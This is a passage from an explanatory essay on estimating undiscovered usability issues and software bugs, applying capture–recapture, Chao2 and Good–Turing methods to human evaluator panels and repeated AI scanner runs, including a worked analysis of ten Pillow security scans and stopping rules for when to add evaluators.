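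MeasuringU looked for this effect in nine of its own tests of websites and mobile apps. Between two and four evaluators independently rated each problem on a three-point scale, and MeasuringU compared the average rating with the number of users affected. The correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.47, with an average of 0.06. Only two differed significantly from zero, and one was negative, meaning that less severe problems tended to affect more users in that test.

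In every test, one of the raters had also run the sessions. For the test with the correlation of 0.47, the researchers sent the same 29 descriptions to an experienced outsider, whose ratings gave a correlation of only 0.21. With so few problems, the drop could be partly chance, but one would also expect a drop if the original raters had remembered which problems were common. If Virzi's raters also knew which problems were common, that could explain some of his correlation.

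Other errors can make a real relation look weaker than it is. When evaluators rated one test's problems again after two days, their new ratings correlated only about 0.5 with the old ones. The frequency estimates were also imprecise, because five of the nine tests had seven users or fewer. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. An average correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence that severity and detectability are unrelated, and the relation may also vary between products. The usability studies still show that a team can't count on finding the severe problems with the first few users.

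### A constant share of high-impact issues

Jung and Na report that about 53% of findings were high-impact at every panel size. They conclude that larger panels "do not merely accumulate low-priority observations".

This conclusion follows if the 53% refers to distinct issues. On their fitted curve, about 17 of the 33 issues that eight evaluators find would be high-impact, as would about 28 of the 52 that another 24 evaluators add. But high-impact issues would then be as common among the later discoveries as among the early ones, which counts against Jung and Na's hypothesis that the critical issues are concentrated in the head.

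Suppose that in the invented system with 100 issues, high-impact issues are more common among the issues that are easier to find. Four of the five easiest are high-impact, along with nine of the 15 in the middle and 20 of the 80 hardest.

| Evaluators | Distinct issues | High-impact issues among them | High-impact share of distinct issues | High-impact share of all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
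| 1 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 61% | 61% |
| 8 | 29.4 | 14.5 | 49% | 61% |
| 32 | 58.1 | 22.5 | 39% | 61% |

The high-impact share of distinct issues falls as the panel finds more of the rarely reported issues. The high-impact share of all reports, counting duplicates, stays at 61% because each evaluator files the same mix of reports on average. Jung and Na don't specify which share they calculated. If their 53% is a share of reports, it would stay constant as the panel grew, whether the serious issues were easy or hard to find, so it wouldn't show that large panels find important new issues or that small panels miss them.

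They also don't say who rated the impact of each finding or by what standard. Language models compiled the issue lists, so they may have assigned the ratings too. The high-impact share was between 52% and 54% for expert, intermediate and novice personas alike. This consistency could mean that impact is unrelated to who finds an issue, or that the rater calls about half of any list high-impact. Because the label covers about half of all findings, it is also too broad to identify a few critical issues, which could still be among the most frequently found.

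### Bugs that maintainers fixed

Paina and colleagues can compare AI findings with the bugs that software maintainers chose to fix, which serve as an outside measure of importance. They assume that people tend to discover the more relevant bugs earlier. If coding agents also found relevant bugs more easily, they should find more of the bugs that maintainers fixed early than of those fixed late.

The researchers tested whether agents tended to find bugs that maintainers had fixed earlier, though their aim was to check whether the models had seen some of the fixes in training. Within each project, they ranked the bugs by fix date, then compared the ranks of the bugs an agent found with those of random selections. After correcting for multiple tests, they detected no preference in any of 27 runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found more early-fixed bugs than expected, but a deviation that strong would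 occur by chance in about one in five sets of 27 tests.

The order of fixes is only a loose guide to severity. Maintainers may correct a trivial bug on the day someone reports it but take months over a serious one that is hard to reproduce. Each bug in the benchmark has a severity grade from low to critical, so researchers could compare detection rates by grade instead, which would be more direct.

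The repeated runs suggest a weak relation between detectability and importance. On average, 7.0% of the findings from one GPT-5.6 Luna run matched a bug that maintainers fixed, compared with 10.5% of the findings that all ten runs reported, which were the easiest for the agent to detect.

Some of this increase may occur because false findings that appear in only a few runs drop out. If 89% of Luna's findings are valid, as the panel of language models judged, removing every false one would raise the match rate only from 7.0% to 7.9%. The researcher who graded a sample by hand was stricter than the panel, so removing false findings could explain more of the increase than this estimate suggests.

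Repetition is still a poor filter for importance. According to the fitted model, about 555 findings appear in all ten runs. At a match rate of 10.5%, about 58 of them would match a fix, compared with about 190 in a single run. A team that kept only the findings from all ten runs would have a somewhat better list but would lose most of the bugs that maintainers went on to fix.

### A rare issue with grave harm

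Suppose the banking service has 100,000 customers and two undiscovered issues. A confusing label slows down 40% of customers, at a cost of 50 cents each. A fault that sends a payment twice affects 1% of them, at an average cost of $400 each. Eight evaluators test the service, each as likely as a customer to run into either issue, and the team fixes whatever they report.

| | Confusing label | Double payment |
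|---|---|---|
| Loss if nobody fixes it | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Chance that eight evaluators miss it | 1.7% | 92% |
| Expected loss remaining after eight evaluators | $340 | $369,000 |
| Expected loss that a ninth evaluator would prevent | $130 | $3,700 |

The panel will almost certainly find the label but will probably miss the double payment, which costs 20 times as much. Each adds one to a count of distinct issues, and both are valued equally if every problem is assigned the same amount, such as the $15,000 in Nielsen and Landauer's examples.

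Almost all the value of a ninth evaluator comes from a 1% chance of running into the double payment. At $600 per evaluator, that issue alone would justify adding evaluators up to the 189th. The team can't make this calculation for an issue it doesn't know about, but it can consider how much the worst undiscovered failure might cost and how rare it might be.

Raising the detection probability is usually cheaper than hiring 180 more evaluators. If the fault occurs when a customer presses "send" again after a slow response, the team could slow the connection and ask each evaluator to retry a payment. If this raised the detection probability from 0.01 to 0.3, eight evaluators would miss the fault only 6% of the time, and the expected remaining loss would fall from $369,000 to about $23,000. To design such a task, the team has to think in advance about which failures would hurt customers most,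 because eight ordinary sessions will probably not reveal this fault.

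## Estimating the issues not yet found and the effort to find them

In the early 1940s, Alexander Steven Corbet came back from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Fisher's answer was 75. Corbet's counts give the same number if one adds up the species he caught an odd number of times, as far as 15, and subtracts those he caught an even number of times:

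(118 + 44 + 29 + …) − (74 + 24 + 22 + …) = 255 − 180 = 75.

To see why, suppose Corbet would catch a particular species λ times on average in two years. The chance that he misses it in the first two years and catches it in the next two is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)). Expanding the bracket as λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − … turns this into the chance of catching the species exactly once, minus the chance of exactly twice, plus the chance of exactly three times, and so on. Adding up each of these chances over all species gives the expected value of the matching count in Corbet's data. This requires no assumption about how many species exist or how common each is.

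If the extra trapping lasts *t* times as long as the original two years, the first count is multiplied by *t*, the second by *t*², the third by *t*³ and so on. For one extra day, *t* is 1/730, so only the first term matters, and Corbet could expect 118/730, or 0.16, new species. The method fails badly for long forecasts. For four more years, *t* is 2, and the sum is 8,388 new species with all 15 counts but −188,220 with the first 14.

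### What the next evaluator will add

The chance that the next observation is of something new is roughly the share of observations so far that are singletons, meaning things seen only once. If 5 of 100 captured butterflies are each the only one of their species in the sample, the next has about a 5% chance of belonging to a new species. *Sufficient sampling for asymptotic minimum species richness estimators* (Chao, Colwell and colleagues, 2009) traces this result to Alan Turing, who used it on intercepted German messages during the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

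For a panel of *n* evaluators, the matching estimate is

new issues expected from the next evaluator ≈ *Q*1/*n*.

This is the average number of new issues added by the last evaluator in a random order. The next evaluator should add slightly fewer, because the list will already include one more evaluator's findings. The estimate assumes that the next evaluator comes from the same pool as the others and does the same tasks independently.

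The banking team has three singletons from four evaluators, so a fifth evaluator should find at most 0.75 of a new issue, worth $750 against a fee of $600. As before, treating D and E as one problem would reverse the decision to hire a fifth, because only one singleton would be left.

### Ten identical scans of Pillow

*The History Is the Detector* reports larger counts from Pillow, a Python library for handling images. Researchers at IBM ran their scanner BugStone-E2E ten times on an old version of the library. A fixed program picked out 8,115 places in the code that might contain a security flaw, and OpenAI's model gpt-5-mini judged each of them. The places and instructions were the same in every run, so the results differ only because the model's verdicts do.

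Each of the ten runs produced between 125 and 147 findings, 134 on average. Together they produced 243 distinct findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

| Runs pooled | Distinct findings (average) | Share of the ten-run total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 55% |
| 2 | 166 | 68% |
| 3 | 184 | 76% |
| 5 | 208 | 86% |
| 10 | 243 | 100% |

The local exponent between one run and ten is 0.26, far below Jung and Na's 0.69, because the runs share so many findings. That low exponent may be specific to the scanner, since findings recurred much less when the researchers ran OpenAI's own security scanner ten times on the same code.

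Ten runs produced 55 singletons, so the eleventh should add about 5.5 findings. A run cost $161 on average, so each new finding would cost about $29. Similarly, 55 of the 1,343 reports were singletons, so about 4% of the next run's reports should be new.

The runs varied widely around the average. Two of the ten each contributed only one finding that no other run made, while another contributed ten. A team that stopped after one run that found little new might therefore be reacting to chance.

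### Two lists and their overlap

Two runs are enough for a first estimate of the total number of findings. On average, the second Pillow run reported 76% of the first run's findings. If its 134 findings were also 76% of everything there was to find, the total would be 134/0.76, or about 176.

This is **capture–recapture**. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking those they catch and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the two lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ entries and share *m*, a version by Douglas Chapman that behaves better with small counts is

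estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1.

Stephen Eick and colleagues applied capture-recapture to software inspection in 1992, treating the defects each inspector found as one catch. As Takamatsu and colleagues note, Eick's team used it on 13 sessions reviewing planned features, but nobody knew how many defects those plans contained.

In Pillow's case, the estimate from two runs is too low, since ten runs found 243. The method assumes that a finding on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. But both runs tend to report the easy findings, which inflates the overlap and lowers the estimate. If two inspectors divide a document between them, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is too high.

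Dependence between the inspectors' findings matters as much to the estimate as the amount of data. Suppose a document has 100 defects and each of two inspectors finds 30. If they work independently and all the defects are equally hard to find, about nine defects should appear on both lists, and Chapman's formula estimates a total of 95. If 18 appear on both lists because both inspectors notice the obvious defects, the estimate falls to 50. If only three do because the inspectors concentrated on different chapters, it rises to 239.

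### A lower bound from singletons and pairs

Anne Chao's estimator **Chao2** uses the whole panel. It needs only the number of distinct issues observed, the number of singletons *Q*1, and *Q*2, the number of issues that exactly two evaluators reported:

estimated total = observed issues + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *Q*1²/(2*Q*2).

The second term estimates *Q*0, the number of issues that nobody has reported. Chao and Colwell (2017), in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*, derive it from a standard inequality. Give each issue a weight *w* = (1 − *p*)^*n*, its chance of being missed by all *n* evaluators, and write *r* for *p*/(1 − *p*). The expected counts are then

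- *Q*0 = Σ*w*
- *Q*1 = *n* × Σ*wr*
- *Q*2 = (*n*(*n* − 1)/2) × Σ*wr*².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σ*wr*)² is at most Σ*w* × Σ*wr*². Substituting the three counts and rearranging gives the formula with "at least" in place of "equals", so Chao2 estimates a minimum. The two sides are equal only if every issue has the same detection probability.

The derivation assumes that evaluators are independent and that each has the same probability of finding a given issue. That probability can vary across issues in any way.

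The invented system with 100 issues shows how far the minimum can fall below the true number of issues. The table uses the expected counts for each panel size.

| Evaluators | Issues found | *Q*1/*n* | What the next evaluator really adds | Chao2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19.9 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 35 |
| 8 | 29.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 51 |
| 16 | 41.7 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 75 |
| 32 | 58.1 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 99 |

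The estimate of how many new issues the next evaluator will find is close from the start, but after eight evaluators the estimated total is about half the true total. The estimated total becomes accurate at 32 evaluators, when the panel has found nearly all the easier issues and the remaining ones are equally hard to find.

For Pillow, *The History Is the Detector* reports a Chao2 total of about 302, of which the ten runs found 80.4%. The paper doesn't give *Q*2, but 23 is the only whole number that reproduces both figures:

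243 + 0.9 × 55²/(2 × 23) = 302.

The usual 95% interval for Chao2 would run from about 273 to 361. It is probably too narrow, because the scanner evaluated nearby code locations in batches, and verdicts within a batch tended to change together.

Based on the published averages, the Chao2 estimate would have been about 176 issues after two runs, the same as capture–recapture, and about 207 after three. Ten runs found more issues than either estimate. The estimate of 302 may also be too low, so a team should check whether it keeps rising with more runs before relying on it.

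### How many more runs

Chao2 implies that 59 findings were still missing after ten runs. The tenth run added 5.5 new findings on average, so about 65 were missing before it. It found about 8.5% of those, which suggests that each missing finding has about an 8.5% chance of appearing in any given run. An eleventh run should find 8.5% of the remaining 59, or 5.0 new findings, slightly fewer than the 5.5 from the simpler estimate.

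After *k* more runs, about 59 × 0.915^*k* findings would still be missing. To find 95% of the 302, a team has to reduce that number to 15, which takes 15.4 more runs, or 16 in practice. The sufficient-sampling formula of Chao and colleagues also gives 15.4, because it too treats the missing findings as equally likely to appear.

Their rule for finding every issue is to keep going until the expected number of singletons falls below one half. This takes far longer because new singletons keep appearing while later runs find the old ones again. For Pillow, it takes about 81 more runs, or eight times the original effort, and costs about $13,000.

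Surveys of animals and plants follow a similar pattern. For seven published datasets, Chao and colleagues estimated that reaching 90% of the species would take an additional 0.33 to 1.10 times the original effort, with a median of 0.80, compared with 0.76 for Pillow. Finding all the species would take an additional 1.05 to 10.67 times the original effort. In one dataset, 18 forest plots had yielded 33 of an estimated 39 ant species, and finding the last six would take 62 more plots.

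In simulations based on large surveys of moths and trees, the method performed well but was slightly conservative with small samples. Those simulations measured progress towards the estimated total, but the true total may be higher. If Pillow's missing findings differ in how likely they are to appear, more than 59 are missing. By the same mathematics, further runs would then reach 287 findings sooner than predicted, on average, but 287 would be less than 95% of the true total.

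### What the Pillow estimate leaves out

The figure of 302 estimates how many places this scanner would ever report, not the number of flaws in Pillow. Pillow's developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities that were already in the old version. Sixteen of them never reached the AI model. The program that picks out suspicious places missed 14 of those 16, eight of them because the scanner had no rule for that type of flaw, and a filter removed the other two.

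Five of the 21 known vulnerabilities reached the model. A typical run reported one of them, and the ten runs together reported four. Repetition worked well for these five, but no number of runs could find the other 16, because they never reached the model. The ten runs had therefore found 80% of the total estimated by Chao2 but only 19% of the known vulnerabilities. Writing rules for the missing types would probably help this scanner more than an eleventh run.

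Many of the 302 may also be harmless. Nearly all the differences between runs arose because the model labeled the same place a flaw in one run and a false alarm in another. A typical singleton is therefore a place that the model labeled a flaw in only one of the ten runs. The researchers did not test the findings by running the code, so nobody knows how many of the 55 singletons are real flaws.

False singletons have a large effect on Chao2 because the formula squares *Q*1. If 27 of the 55 were false, removing them would lower the observed total from 243 to 216 and the estimated number of missing findings from 59 to 15. Unmerged duplicates have a similar effect but should matter little here, because the scanner identifies a finding by its location.

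In the security scans by Tal and colleagues, most of the singletons were outside the reference list. By the *Q*1/*n* estimate, a sixth run of every configuration should add about 16 findings outside that list and fewer than five on it. A forecast for both groups together would therefore mostly count findings that may or may not be flaws.

### When there is no total to estimate

Chao2 always gives a finite estimate of the total, even when the number of findings has no limit. The model that Paina and colleagues fitted to GPT-5.6 Luna's bug reports has no such limit. Chao2 estimates a total of about 11,000 findings from the counts that model implies for ten runs, but the fitted curve passes 11,000 at about the 29th run and keeps rising.

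Under an exact power law with exponent *b*, singletons make up a share *b* of the list, and the Chao2 estimate equals the observed count divided by 1 − *b*. With *b* at 0.69, Chao2 would imply that a panel had found 31% of the issues, regardless of the panel's size. If the estimated share of issues found hardly rises as a team adds evaluators, the team has no basis for estimating the total number of issues.

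Statisticians have made longer forecasts less erratic by shrinking the later terms in Corbet's sum. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied this **smoothed Good–Turing** method to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked each model thousands of times to name theorems or diseases, checked the answers against databases, and estimated how many more it would name in 100 times as many answers. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and the estimated total was 1,189.

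Some of the estimates contradict one another. Mistral-7B's estimated total is 1,723 for diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 for all human diseases, which include the first group. DeepSeek-V3's estimated total is 241 for theorems alone but 203 for theorems, lemmas, formulas and similar items together. Checking the answers removed false entries before the calculation, so the likely cause is how far the forecast extends beyond the data.

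### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

A team about to release software may care more about how many users will run into the remaining defects than about how many defects remain. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies Turing's ratio to this problem. If beta testers run into defects 200 times, counting repeats, and ten defects come up only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter is with an undiscovered defect is 10/200, or 5%.

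They call this an upper bound because some singletons are fairly common defects that happened to appear once, which makes the ratio slightly too high on average, though it can easily be too low in a single test. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true chance 0.277, but the estimate was at or above the true chance in only 53% of samples. A team that wants a guarantee has to add a margin for sampling error.

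The 5% is a share of encounters, so it can differ from the risk per user. If 1,000 testers had those 200 encounters, the expected number of new defects for the next user is 10/1,000, or 0.01. If each user runs into several defects, the 5% understates the risk per user.

The method needs data that record every encounter with an issue, such as automatic crash reports. Public bug trackers are unsuitable because most bugs have one entry however many people they affect. The estimate also applies only to the software as tested. If the team fixes a defect that stopped many testers at the sign-in screen, users can reach pages that few testers saw, and the team then needs new data.

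Böhme's *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as the discovery of species, had already used the same ratio to decide when a fuzzing campaign can stop. If 20 behaviours have each appeared exactly once in a million random inputs, the next input has about a 20-in-a-million chance of triggering a new one. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that this chance depends on how the tool generates inputs. A file that a fuzzer produces once in a million attempts may be one that customers open every day. Likewise, Pillow's 4% applies to the next AI report, not to the next user.

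### Capture–recapture with AI auditors and judges

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) mentions two recent attempts to apply capture–recapture to the output of language models. One estimated how complete an AI security audit was by having the AI examine a web application from several angles and treating each angle as a separate catch. The other used AI judges to count wrong labels in a dataset. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a plain count of the errors found.

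Such intervals are wide when the overlap is small. If two judges each find ten errors and have two in common, Chapman's formula gives a total of 39. The total is 60 if they have one in common and 120 if they have none, so one judge's decision about one label can double the estimate.

Theodoro's own experiments concern actions that AI agents took but no log recorded. When the estimate relied on two logs that the same outage could interrupt, it nearly always missed the true count. Adding a record of the system's final state, which misses actions for other reasons, made the estimate accurate in most runs. When the method failed, its output often didn't show it.

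Two runs of one AI model, like the two logs, tend to miss the same things. To estimate the total number of issues, a team would do better to compare an AI panel's list with one from a different source, such as users' support requests, because the two are less likely to miss issues for the same reasons. The estimate still leaves out issues that neither source can detect.

### When to stop

A team can stop after a fixed number of evaluators, after finding a target share of the estimated total issues, or when finding another new issue would take too much effort. The table applies these rules to Pillow, using the Chao2 forecast beyond ten runs.

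| Rule | Total runs | Cost | Expected distinct findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five runs | 5 | $805 | 208 |
| 90% of the estimated total | 18 | $2,900 | 273 |
| Stop when a new finding costs over $100 | 23 | $3,700 | 284 |
| 95% of the estimated total | 26 | $4,190 | 288 |
| The whole estimated total | 92 | $14,800 | 302 |

A fixed number of evaluators is easy to budget for and makes products comparable, but it isn't adjusted for what the panel finds. The team should report how likely one evaluator must be to find an issue for a panel of that size to catch it, along with *Q*1 and *Q*2, so that readers can make their own estimates.

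A target share of issues adapts to the product but depends on the least reliable of the estimates. Because Chao2 estimates a minimum for the total, a team that believes it has found 90% of the reachable issues may have found a much smaller share. The team should report the estimate's interval and how the estimate changed as evaluators joined, and state that the share excludes issues its evaluators can't detect.

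The cost rule needs only *Q*1/*n*, the best-founded estimate of the three, and follows Nielsen and Landauer's advice to compare an evaluator's cost with the value of what that evaluator will find. The price should include checking. If a share *v* of new findings is real, then

cost of the next real issue = (cost of a run/new findings per run + cost of checking one finding)/*v*.

For Pillow, the first term is $29. If checking a finding cost $20 and half the new findings were real, the next real flaw would cost nearly $100. The team should report *v* for singletons specifically, because a sample from the whole list would include many findings that every run repeats. Using a cheaper model would also change the cost estimate. One GPT-5.6 Luna run on the same places cost $71 and reported 125 findings, nearly as many as a run that cost $161.

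For repeated AI runs, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, recommend reporting both the mean and spread of single runs and the cumulative result after merging. They also distinguish runs that start afresh from runs that can see earlier findings. The estimates above apply only to runs that start afresh, because an agent that can see earlier findings will avoid repeating them and produce more singletons.

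Jung and Na recommend four evaluators for monitoring and eight to 12 for audits, a fixed-number rule based mainly on the reliability of scores. The table applies the other measures to the same panels, using Jung and Na's fitted curve and their cost of 24 cents per session.

| Evaluators | Detection probability needed for a 90% chance of being found | New issues from the next evaluator | Session cost per new issue |
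|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44 | 3.4 | 7 cents |
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 9 cents |
| 12 | 0.17 | 2.5 | 10 cents |

In an audit, even 12 evaluators have only a 46% chance of finding an issue that one user in 20 runs into. The cost rule would justify many more sessions if the new issues were real. A target share would provide no stopping point if the curve followed a power law.

For a product launch, Jung and Na advise adding a targeted study with human users, which can reveal issues that their AI evaluators cannot notice. None of the three rules accounts for these issues.
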